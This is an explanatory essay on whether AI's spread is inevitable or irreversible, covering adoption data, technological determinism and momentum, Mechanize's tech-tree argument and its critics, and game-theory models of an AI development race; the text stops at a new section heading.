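# Is the spread of AI irreversible? Technological inevitability and the momentum of AI deployment

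## What it means to call AI inevitable or irreversible

Technological inevitability is the idea that a technology will arrive and spread whatever any particular person, company or government decides. Writers have applied the idea to the steam mill, the atomic bomb and the World Wide Web, and many now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Those who consider AI inevitable usually cite rivalry between companies and between states, the money already spent, and the growing dependence of ordinary work on AI systems. Their opponents reply that people created these conditions and could reverse them, though with some sacrifice. Much of the disagreement is about what "inevitable" and "irreversible" mean, and some of it is about how far AI has spread.

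### AI use in late 2026

ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg. It had 900 million in February. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

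Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the share of the world's working-age people using any generative AI product, meaning a system that produces text, images or computer code on request, rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in a quarter. It reached 18.8% the next quarter, according to the Chinese portal 凤凰网 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft estimates these shares by scaling up anonymised usage data from its own platforms to each country's population aged 15 to 64. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Of the roughly 5.3 billion people of that age, 18.8% is about a billion, which is fewer than OpenAI now reports for ChatGPT alone. The two counts are months apart and cover different age groups, and one person may hold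 several accounts, so both show little more than the order of magnitude.

The share varies widely between countries. In the second quarter of 2026 it was above 70% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore, 40.6% in South Korea, 33.0% in the United States and 24.7% in Japan. It averaged 28.8% in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, and 凤凰网 noted that this gap was widening. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows the fastest relative growth in Africa and Asia, which is consistent with a widening gap because a country that starts from very little can double its use and still fall further behind in percentage points. Attitudes also vary. Across 37 countries, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found more optimism than concern overall, but high levels of worry in the West.

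The United States has the most detailed surveys. In August 2026, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* found that 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI, nearly twice Microsoft's estimate for the country. Some 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs, but they used it for only 5.3% of all working hours, and the tracker estimates that it saved 2.1% of hours. The share of workers using it had not grown since November 2025, when the same survey put it at about 41%, as Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

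Firms are further behind. In *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) found that 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using it six months later. Large firms use it more, so weighting firms by number of employees raises the share from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper. Comparisons with earlier years need care because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) noted, in November 2025 the Bureau replaced its question about AI in "producing goods or services" with a much wider one about AI in any business function. Allen calculated that adoption under the older wording grew by 68% in the year to September 2025.

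### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls AI inevitable may mean that somebody was bound to invent it (inevitable invention), that its use must keep growing (inevitable growth), or that nobody can now undo its existing use (irreversible use). These claims need different evidence, and any one of them can be true even if the other two are false.

The household telephone is an example. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so the world would plausibly have had telephones soon without either man. But we can't infer from this how many homes would have a landline in 2026, and households have been giving them up for years.

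A technology's spread can be hard to resist even if its invention was a fluke. For much of the twentieth century, each new telephone subscriber gave the neighbours another reason to subscribe, though any household could still cancel its line. This pressure would have been the same if Bell had invented the telephone by accident.

The old telephone network also shows that use can be hard to undo even while it shrinks. In Britain, BT postponed the closure of its copper network from the end of 2025 to January 2027, largely because elderly and disabled people rely on alarms that call for help over the old lines. The network had stopped growing long before, but nobody was willing to cut off the small number of users who remained.

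People often treat evidence for one claim about AI as if it settled another. A billion users is strong evidence that AI has spread quickly but weak evidence that it must keep spreading, and the share of American workers using AI, which stayed flat between November 2025 and August 2026, counts somewhat against that. Defenders of inevitable growth can fairly reply that use can deepen while the number of users stands still. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. But the company left out anyone who sent nothing in their first 28 days, so the finding covers only people who used the product soon after signing up. Neither the number of users nor the depth of their use shows how hard it would be to stop using AI.

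### Two kinds of irreversibility

Use of a technology is technically irreversible if no available means could undo it. For example, nobody can find and delete every copy of a file that thousands of strangers have saved to their own disks. Use is practically irreversible if someone could undo it, but doing so would require sacrifices or a degree of agreement that no one with the power to act will accept. For example, a government could close every motorway in its country tomorrow, but none will.

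The difference matters because only practical irreversibility depends on who is deciding and what they fear. After a disaster, ministers may accept losses that none of them would accept in an ordinary year. People who say of AI that "the genie is out of the bottle" are describing technical irreversibility, but the reasons they give (jobs, investment, foreign rivals) are mostly reasons for the practical kind.

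Whether AI can be reversed also depends on what is meant by "AI", because the term covers several things that stop in different ways. One is frontier development, the training of models more capable than any existing ones. Developers could halt this and leave every current product running. Another is the hosted service, such as ChatGPT, which runs on the company's own computers and which customers use over the internet. The company can switch it off, and the only obstacles are practical ones, namely lost revenue and disruption to customers who have built their work around it.

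Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. These open-weight models are the clearest example of technical irreversibility in AI, because nobody can recall the file once it has been copied. Their use can still be restricted, since running a model takes chips and electricity, and a government can make it an offence to sell services based on one.

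Lastly, a single sector or country can reverse its own use of AI. A school system can refuse AI marking, or a court can refuse AI evidence, while everyone else carries on. This kind of reversal needs the least agreement. Whether it is bearable depends on fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills and older systems that could still do the work. AI is used in 5.3% of working hours in the United States, so the country as a whole should have plenty of fallback capacity, but particular offices may have little left.

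### Technological determinism, strong and weak

The claim that AI's growth is inevitable usually rests on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it, with little room for choice. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists.

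Strong determinism is the view that people will build whatever they can, and that laws or protests can at most change when. On a related argument, inventions follow one another in a fixed order, each becoming almost unavoidable once its ingredients exist. Weak determinism is the more limited view that a new technology makes some ways of living easier and others harder, while law, money and custom determine which of them people adopt.

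The weak form is hard to deny, and for that reason it supports very little. Nobody doubts that cheap text-writing software changes offices, but it does not follow that every office must have it. Arguments that AI is inevitable often start from the weak form, which their readers accept, and end with a conclusion that only the strong form would justify. The strong form fits the historical record poorly. Inventors produce many workable things that nobody adopts, and historians who have closely studied the origins of technologies generally conclude, as Smith puts it, that technologies are "social products, susceptible to democratic controls."

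Public discussion has not followed the historians. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) takes as its main example a video lecture in which the US senator Bernie Sanders describes AI as a force that will transform the country and that Americans must respond to. The essay criticizes nearly every influential American who speaks about AI for the same view. This criticism seems too strong, at least of Sanders, whose position is at most weakly determinist. By the essay's own account, he denies that the worst outcome is inevitable and proposes a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the rich to prevent it.

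The essay is more persuasive about how believing a technology is inevitable affects what people do. It cites the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might soon be possible and hinting at German interest. The United States built the bomb to get it before Germany, which turned out never to have mounted a sustained effort. People who believe a technology is coming regardless may do the work that brings it about. If so, the number of people who think AI is inevitable isn't evidence that it is, because their belief helps cause its spread.

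### Momentum, and how a system loses it

The historian Thomas Hughes, a contributor to Smith's volume, offered a theory that takes determinists' observations seriously but does not accept their conclusion. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he compared the growth of electric power in Chicago, Berlin and London between 1880 and 1930. Engineers in the three cities knew the same physics and could buy much the same equipment, yet they built very different systems. In Chicago, the utility manager Samuel Insull bought out competitors and supplied the city from a few large stations. In London, Parliament and the boroughs protected local control, and just before the First World War the city had about 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies. These differences came from politics, which could easily shape the technology while it was still young.

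Electrical systems became harder to change as they grew. Power stations last for decades, and their owners had borrowed to build them. Manufacturers tooled up for particular voltages, and universities trained engineers whose careers depended on the existing system. Hughes called this technological momentum, meaning that a technical system is easy to shape when it is new and hard to redirect once capital, skills and institutions have grown around it. London's patchwork lasted for many years after engineers had lost patience with it. In 1926 Parliament set up a Central Electricity Board to build a national grid, and regions on other frequencies had to convert, which meant altering or replacing motors in homes and factories.

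Determinists hold that technology drives society at every stage. For Hughes, society mostly shapes a system while it is young, and the system does more of the shaping as it matures. A system therefore gains momentum over time and can also lose it. Hughes's example of such a loss was the American car industry after the 1973 oil embargo. Higher petrol prices led buyers to choose small imported cars, environmental campaigners won laws on exhaust and fuel economy, and Detroit's manufacturers, who had opposed such laws, redesigned their cars. The change took pressure on several parts of the system at once. But Americans kept driving, so the case is better evidence that people can redirect a mature system than that they can abandon one.

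On this view, the useful question about AI is how much momentum it has acquired, and where. AI still looks young when measured by working hours, but it may already be much older when measured by capital. Heavy spending can produce lock-in, where past adoption makes a technology hard to leave even when another choice would now be better.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is difficult to act while a technology is young and still easy and cheap to change. At that stage, people do not know what its effects will be. By the time they do, so much else depends on it that controlling it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British Royal Commission on the motor car, in the first decade of the twentieth century, thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw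 up from untarred roads.

The early warnings about AI, many of them from the people building it, don't necessarily set it apart from earlier technologies, because they predict quite different harms and not all of them can be right. Technology and Society adds that AI tools' capabilities change so quickly that protective strategies may be impossible to devise. A regulator may find that last year's model is already in daily use while the effects of this year's are still unknown.

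Open-weight models pose a worse problem than the dilemma Collingridge described. He assumed an early period in which a technology is easy to correct. An open-weight model has no such period once strangers have downloaded it, because recall becomes impossible within days of release, before anyone has had time to learn what the model does in the world.

Collingridge advises making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available while a technology's effects are still unknown, rather than treating control as hopeless. For a hospital or a tax office adopting AI, that means paying to keep staff who can do the work without it, before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

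## Is technological development fixed in advance?

Collingridge's advice to keep alternatives available is useful only if people can choose between technologies. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people mostly can't. Theirs is the strongest recent case for inevitability. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate every job in the economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They say barriers, such as banning some technologies and promoting others, can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor.

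### The argument from the tech tree

The argument relies on the idea of a "tech tree", a phrase from strategy games in which each discovery makes further ones available. It runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses.

Premise 2: Once the ingredients exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do so independently.

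The third premise is that societies isolated from one another arrive at the same basic technologies, which suggests that most problems have only one efficient solution.

The fourth premise is that people can give up a technology if a substitute works about as well, but fail to hold back one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.

Premise 5: AI that replaces workers will have such an advantage over AI that merely helps them.

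Conclusion: Full automation is inevitable, and the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to bring it about.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear power and human cloning look like counterexamples, but argue that nuclear power had substitutes and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

### Earlier and more cautious versions

The economist Robert Heilbroner also argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". Like Mechanize's founders, he cited simultaneous invention. He added that technology makes no sudden leaps, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Inventions require existing knowledge and manufacturing skill. James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit their steam engine's piston to its cylinder because metalworking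 was not yet accurate enough.

Heilbroner's other evidence was that scientists can predict in general terms what technology will be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead. The record of such predictions is mixed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a history of forecasts about transformative AI, recounts that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. These misses don't refute Heilbroner, who was thinking of broad capabilities rather than curves. But even a perfect record of prediction would not show that people must develop the technologies they foresee.

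Heilbroner claimed much less than Mechanize does. He said his evidence made a fixed sequence plausible but did not prove it, and he confined the claim to societies that want to develop a technology of production. He also thought technology seems to run by itself only in a particular period of history, when markets and science have sped up technical change and the institutions that could guide it are still rudimentary. On his account, this could change if the public built stronger means of control.

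Another forerunner is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease". The condition is important because the debate over halting AI is about whether to stop some of those efforts. If every government permanently shut down AI research, the conjecture would not be false. It also doesn't specify when or in what order capabilities will arrive, or whether people will use them, so someone could accept it and still think that a country can keep AI out of its schools for a century.

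### What simultaneous discovery shows

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found how to make aluminium by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite, which is still how the world produces it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Barnett and colleagues also cite the telephone, for which Bell and Gray filed papers on the same day. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing that day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth.

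The sociologist Robert Merton, whom both they and Heilbroner cite, held that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that it is single discoveries that need explaining. As the historian John Hedley Brooke summarises his view, most single discoveries would have been multiple ones if somebody had not got there first. Merton's evidence was how much scientists worry about priority, which they would have little reason to do if nobody else were close.

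All this is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but much weaker evidence that societies have no choice. Hall and Héroult lived in similar industrial economies, could read the same chemistry, and knew that cheap aluminium would find buyers. People looking for the same thing in such similar circumstances will often both find it, but that doesn't show that it would be found in a society where nobody was looking. The historical record is also biased in Merton's favour, because historians can count the inventions that people made twice but not the possible inventions that nobody made.

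Some technologies came late or disappeared. Luke Drago points out in *Technocalvinism*, a section-by-section reply to Mechanize, that the ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century. Roman concrete went out of use for nearly two thousand years. These cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that inventions appear soon after their prerequisites exist, but they are compatible with the weaker idea that everything is eventually invented.

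Simultaneous discovery also does not imply that each problem has only one solution. Heilbroner quotes a count by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan of 21 basically different means of flying, at least eight methods of geophysical prospecting and four ways to make uranium explode. Gilfillan argued that because such inventions arrive in clusters, something must be causing them. The clusters support the idea that a need and a body of knowledge lead to inventions, but the existence of 21 ways to fly is also a good reason to doubt that engineers had no choice about which to build.

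Barnett and colleagues' example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Drago replies that this short gap resulted from unusual decisions. Google published the design behind modern language models, though keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. These decisions probably did bring AI forward by some years, but they don't show that nobody would have built it otherwise. Several companies had comparable models soon afterwards, and this evidence of simultaneous discovery supports Mechanize's position.

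### What isolated societies show

Comparing societies that had no contact avoids one weakness of the Hall and Héroult case, because inventors in those societies could not have read the same journals. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. According to Barnett and colleagues, the Aztecs and the Spanish still shared many features, including irrigated farming, street grids around public plazas, currency, tax-gathering bureaucracies and standing armies. They conclude that certain technologies and social structures "must emerge at given developmental stages", whatever a society's culture.

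Mechanize's founders also list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations invented independently. Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long and almost perfectly straight, and carried their goods along them on foot. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart. Drago rejects it because people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and because the Incas used llamas as pack animals. The llamas are a poor example, since they lived far to the south, in mountains where roads often had steps. The argument about handcarts is stronger, because a flat limestone road is close to ideal for them. Mechanize's founders are right that Mesoamericans invented the wheel, but the case contradicts the assumption that people will put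 an invention to its most productive use once they have it.

Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance, has collected other cases in which societies diverged, and defends their relevance in *No True Scotland*. Cahokia, a large Native American city near present-day St Louis, was the centre of a complex, hierarchical society without writing. The Khitan, who ruled much of northern China from the tenth century, ran two systems of government side by side. The cities of the Indus Valley had a script, trade and monuments, but seem to have been far more equal than the early states of the same period. In Neolithic Britain, subsistence farmers built Silbury Hill, an artificial mound comparable in volume to the smaller pyramids at Giza. One archaeologist estimated in 1974 that building it took at least as large a share of the society's output as the space programme took of America's.

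A determinist may object that these were not really technological civilisations. Maas answers that if we count only societies with writing, armies and stone monuments as civilisations, then all civilisations developed these things by definition. The surviving evidence also exaggerates how alike societies were, because only some materials last. In the second century AD, for example, the Kushan empire built wooden towers at least 400 feet high at what is now Peshawar, but fires started by lightning eventually destroyed them completely.

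Maas takes a better objection from Heilbroner's later work. Heilbroner thought the effects of technical change were "more contingent" before capitalism, because there was no "economic force field" to guide them. Maas replies that historians can't agree on what started the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can say which earlier choices were irrelevant to it. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because modern AI companies are not isolated as the Maya were. They hire each other's staff and copy each other's products within months, so a choice that could have lasted for centuries among the Maya might last less than a year among AI companies. However, a determinist who argues this way is now relying on market competition to make the outcome likely, rather than on physics or the order of discoveries, and governments do sometimes change the rules of markets.

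### From invention to use

Even if inventions did arrive in a fixed order, nobody would have to use them. Heilbroner himself distinguished between invention and use. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. Engineers introduced interchangeable parts in France and then independently in England, but the method did not catch on in either country, for lack of government interest or customers. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions to overcome. Asterisk's *the universal tech tree* gives the example of the revolver, which existed in the 1500s, some three centuries before it became a common weapon.

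Steam engines, interchangeable parts and revolvers all came into wide use eventually, as determinists can point out. But we remember these inventions partly because they did, and "eventually" can mean a long time. A delay of three centuries hardly matters to someone asking where technological development ends up, but for people who live during the delay, it is the same as not having the technology at all.

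The economist Matt Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, takes a position between Mechanize and its critics. He argues that if human history ran again from the start, many things would turn out differently. Existing technologies can be combined in an enormous number of ways, inventors explore these haphazardly, and a design that gains an early lead by accident tends to attract more users and research. But nature's regularities are the same however people discover them, and the useful combinations may be few. Clancy concludes that policy can probably have a large effect on the "timing, sequence, and details" of technologies, but that the major ones would tend to appear sooner or later. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme. Applied to AI, it suggests that machines able to learn from data were likely to come, but that their arrival in 2022 as a free chatbot open to everyone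 was not settled in advance.

Barnett and colleagues concede much of this. They write that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible, but that forgoing it altogether seems beyond human power. If so, their evidence supports the claim that invention is inevitable but leaves open whether AI's use will grow. Yet their essay ends by predicting the automation of virtually all jobs, which is a claim about use.

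They reach this conclusion through an example about cleaning. Giving a person a better vacuum cleaner improves cleaning, but someone still has to be in every room. If a robot can clean without anyone, a manufacturer can make a thousand of them for a thousand rooms. They say the same logic applies to virtually every job. The example shows why an employer might prefer the robot, but not that the robot will be cheaper than the cleaner everywhere. Heilbroner observed that labour-saving machines find few buyers where labour is plentiful and cheap. The example also doesn't cover work that customers want a person to do, or that the law reserves for people. For instance, a country could still require a human judge in criminal cases even if it had software that decided them better than any judge.

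Drago's alternative is to invest early in AI that helps people work, as governments subsidised wind and solar power before either could compete on price. He thinks such tools might improve faster than automation because they have more customers, but he admits that both paths are speculative. His example also weakens Mechanize's argument less than he believes, because renewable energy is a substitute for coal, and Barnett and colleagues already accept that people can choose between substitutes. They deny that people can refuse a technology that has no substitute. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a human with good tools is a substitute for a fully automated worker, and neither side has evidence that settles this.

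### Can history count against the thesis?

Drago's most serious charge is that Mechanize's thesis is unfalsifiable, meaning no possible observation would count against it. Mechanize first writes that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" once the conditions are right, and later in the essay limits this claim to technologies with an overwhelming advantage. A defender can then always explain a failure to develop a technology by saying that its advantage can't have been overwhelming, and can say that a technology developed after a thousand years was inevitable all along.

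The charge is fair to the essay as written, because it gives no way to measure a technology's advantage except by whether people pursued it. Barnett and colleagues could make their claim testable by naming a capability, estimating in advance what it would be worth to the first country to have it, and setting a date by which some country would have it. They come close when they predict that a nation that refuses AI will "quickly fall far behind the rest of the world". If they specified how quickly and how far, a country that refused AI and kept up would be a counterexample.

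They also say that cloning proves little, because it has been feasible for only about one human generation. It is reasonable to want a longer trial, but the same standard applies to the evidence for their own view, and generative AI has been in wide use for only four years.

### How the claim of inevitability is used

The claim that nobody can stop AI affects what people do, whether or not it is true. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight held by a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. She read about 15 hours of testimony and grouped passages from it into three themes: that AI is inevitable, that its potential benefits are tremendous, and that American companies are building it in the national interest.

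William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described only two options for his company, though he never called AI inevitable. It could release its systems gradually so that society could adjust, or build a very powerful one in secret and release it all at once. Leach notes that Altman left out the option of not building such systems. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the experts' proposal to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

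Leach argues that industry witnesses supplied this idea and that it led senators to dismiss slowing AI down. Her evidence for the first claim is thin. Senator Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked up the phrase from him. She quotes examples without counting how often each theme came up, and she gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16, ten of them from industry, in another. She is also openly critical of AI. On the second claim, Blumenthal's belief that a pause would not happen narrowed the options he considered, but he still wanted to regulate. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to have a licence.

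Dally was right about published algorithms, but he left out the chips that large models need. Those chips are Nvidia's main product, and nobody can send them at the press of a button. Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony, which presented AI both as unstoppable and as so fragile that heavy regulation would stall it. The witnesses could reply that AI will advance somewhere whatever Congress does, and that only America's lead is fragile. That reply is consistent, but it is an argument about rivalry with China rather than about the nature of technology.

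Company leaders make similar claims in writing. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic. Altman places AI after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up the research behind it as "deep learning worked". Barkett argues that this makes the result of particular investments look like the next stage of history. This reading is persuasive for Altman, although he also writes that "human will", which people can withhold, paves the path. It is less persuasive for Amodei. In the passage Barkett relies on, Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get it there faster. This is a hedged claim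 about politics, not a claim that AI had to come. Barkett also acknowledges that two essays can't show how readers responded.

In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits argues that we should first ask who is claiming that AI's dominance is inevitable and why, since companies that sell AI profit when customers believe they have no choice. A firm that fears being left behind may buy AI before it has worked out what it needs. The warning is useful, but having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false. Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds the kind of AI he recommends instead. Some people who gain nothing from the belief are also drawn to it. *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* (2025), an academic debate piece, calls AI both irredeemably harmful and "seemingly inevitable",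 then sets out ways to contest it.

Eisikovits also gives the example of smartphones, which Americans treated as a fact of life for about fifteen years before school districts across the country began to ban them because of evidence about teenagers' mental health. The bans didn't make smartphones rare, but they show that a single sector can reverse its own use of a technology.

### A belief that helps to make itself true

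The fear of a rival behind Einstein's letter to Roosevelt also appears in Fisher and Severini's history of ideas about AI. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that a "technological singularity", a point at which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, was bound to come. Ten years later he added a reason based on human nature: creating superintelligent machines would bring such a large advantage that people would do anything to be first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is.

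They reach this conclusion by reasoning and don't measure how much the belief has affected investment. A belief can bring about an outcome only if the outcome depends on what people do. So if faith in AGI helps produce AGI, then physics and the tech tree did not fix its arrival, and doubt could have slowed it, at least for a time. Mechanize's founders could accept this and reply that the belief was itself bound to spread, given the rewards. But that is a prediction about investors and governments, and the histories of aluminium and the wheel don't support it.

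### "If I don't, someone else will"

Inevitability also gives the people who build AI a moral defense of their work. If the only choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it, then an engineer who refuses to help prevents nothing. Drago calls this outlook "technocalvinism", after the doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved, and compares it with the excuse of following orders. He argues that incentives explain why people do things but don't remove their responsibility.

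The excuse has a stronger defence than Drago allows. We usually judge an action partly by what would have happened without it. If a company would fill a post within a week with someone equally able, refusing it changes almost nothing except who holds it. Refusing may even do harm if the replacement is more reckless. In a well-known 1973 example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. He knows that if he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more zealously. If only the consequences count, George should probably take the job. Some people who join AI companies to make the technology safer reason similarly, and they may sometimes be right. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, because people are especially responsible for what they themselves do.

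This defence depends on the worker making no difference, or making things better. That conflicts with an advertisement that asks engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable", because engineers who accelerate it make a difference to when it happens. Drago adds that an outcome that was certain would need no recruits, and points out that Marx wrote a manifesto to bring about a revolution he considered a law of history. He also notes that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and reportedly had to add another 500 million. Companies do not pay such sums for people they can easily replace. Still, a researcher can be worth that much to Meta because he puts it ahead of its rivals, even if he hardly changes when somebody in the industry succeeds.

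Barnett and colleagues rest their case on the claim that full automation is good and that sooner is better, because it could bring medical cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people now alive. This is a legitimate moral argument, and if it is correct, they don't need the excuse that others would have done the work anyway. But it has to be weighed against the risks of speed, and Barnett himself has described one of the largest. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, he put the chance that wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years at roughly one in three. Mechanize's founders expect redistribution and investments to support people in that case. Governments would need time to arrange this, and they would have a year less for each year that someone speeds up automation.

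The excuse also becomes weaker as the person or body using it gains power. A junior engineer can truthfully say that others are waiting to take the job. The head of one of the few companies able to train frontier models has far fewer possible replacements, and those companies together, or the governments that regulate them, could not use the excuse at all. When each developer continues because the others will, each may be telling the truth about its own position, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. How much one company's refusal would achieve depends on how close behind its rivals are and whether they would stop too.

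## Competition between companies and between states

Rivalry between companies or between states could make AI's growth inevitable even if the nature of the technology doesn't. Whether rivalry has this effect depends on what each rival would do if it could count on the others to stop.

### Adopting what nobody wanted

The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". A society can end up with a technology it didn't want, because societies that decline it lose wars or markets to those that adopt it, and then have to copy the winners or submit to them. The pressure comes from other societies, although to the people living through the change, technology seems to be driving their society.

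Nineteenth-century Japan illustrates how competition between states can push a country to adopt new technology. In 1853 an American squadron that included two steam frigates sailed into Edo Bay, and within a few years Japan had signed trade treaties on terms it disliked. The government that took power in 1868 opened a railway in 1872, introduced conscription in 1873 and forbade most samurai to wear swords in public in 1876. The reformers' slogan, "rich country, strong army", reflected a response to rivals more than enthusiasm for the technology itself. Many samurai opposed the reforms. Some rebelled in 1877, and the new conscript army defeated them.

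Dafoe's theory applies mainly at a large scale, over a century and across many countries, where competition narrows what societies can do. No great power of 1900 managed without railways, but countries could still choose how to build them. The Belgian state built its country's first main lines, Britain left the work to private companies, and Russia chose a wider gauge than its neighbours. The theory can therefore be right about long-term change but of little use in predicting what will happen within a decade.

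Competition can force rivals to adopt a technology only if it gives a real advantage, the rivals are close enough to exploit it, and nobody above them has the power to change the rules. Early evidence suggests that AI does not yet give ordinary businesses a decisive advantage. If it did, firms without it would be closing or hurrying to copy the others, but about four in five American businesses did not use AI in the first half of 2026 and were still trading. The pressure may just be slow, since large firms adopt first and could undercut small ones later. Developers of frontier models face much sharper competition, because many of their customers can switch to another company's model in an afternoon.

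### When racing pays whatever the rival does

People who talk about an "AI race" usually confuse two situations that are distinct in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. In both, two developers each choose whether to race or hold back without knowing the other's choice. The scores in the table are invented, and higher is better.

| Your choice | Your rival's choice | Your score in a prisoner's dilemma | Your score in a stag hunt |
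|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 3 | 5 |
| Race | Holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Race | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back | Races | 0 | 0 |

When competition between AI developers is modeled as a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing scores 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Two rational developers therefore both race and score 1 each, although they would score 3 each if both held back. Trust does not solve this, because a developer certain that its rival will hold back still scores higher by racing.

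Restraint becomes possible if the two meet again and again. Game theorists call the four scores the temptation (T = 5), the reward (R = 3), the punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Suppose each developer holds back until the other races, and from then on always races. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a developer gives to each round compared with the one before it. Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Racing brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

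δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A developer with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 holds back, because holding back has a value of 30 and racing has a value of 14. If δ is 0.3, the developer races, because the values are about 4.3 for holding back and 5.4 for racing.

This restraint is fragile. If a developer can race for two rounds before its rival notices, the weight it must place on future rounds for restraint to hold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, so any agreement depends heavily on verification. The chance that there will be no next round also lowers a developer's effective weight. A patient developer with δ = 0.9 that thinks each round has an even chance of being the last has an effective weight of only 0.45, so it races. Anyone who believes that the first company to build superintelligent AI will win permanently is in effect playing a single round.

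### When restraint depends on trust

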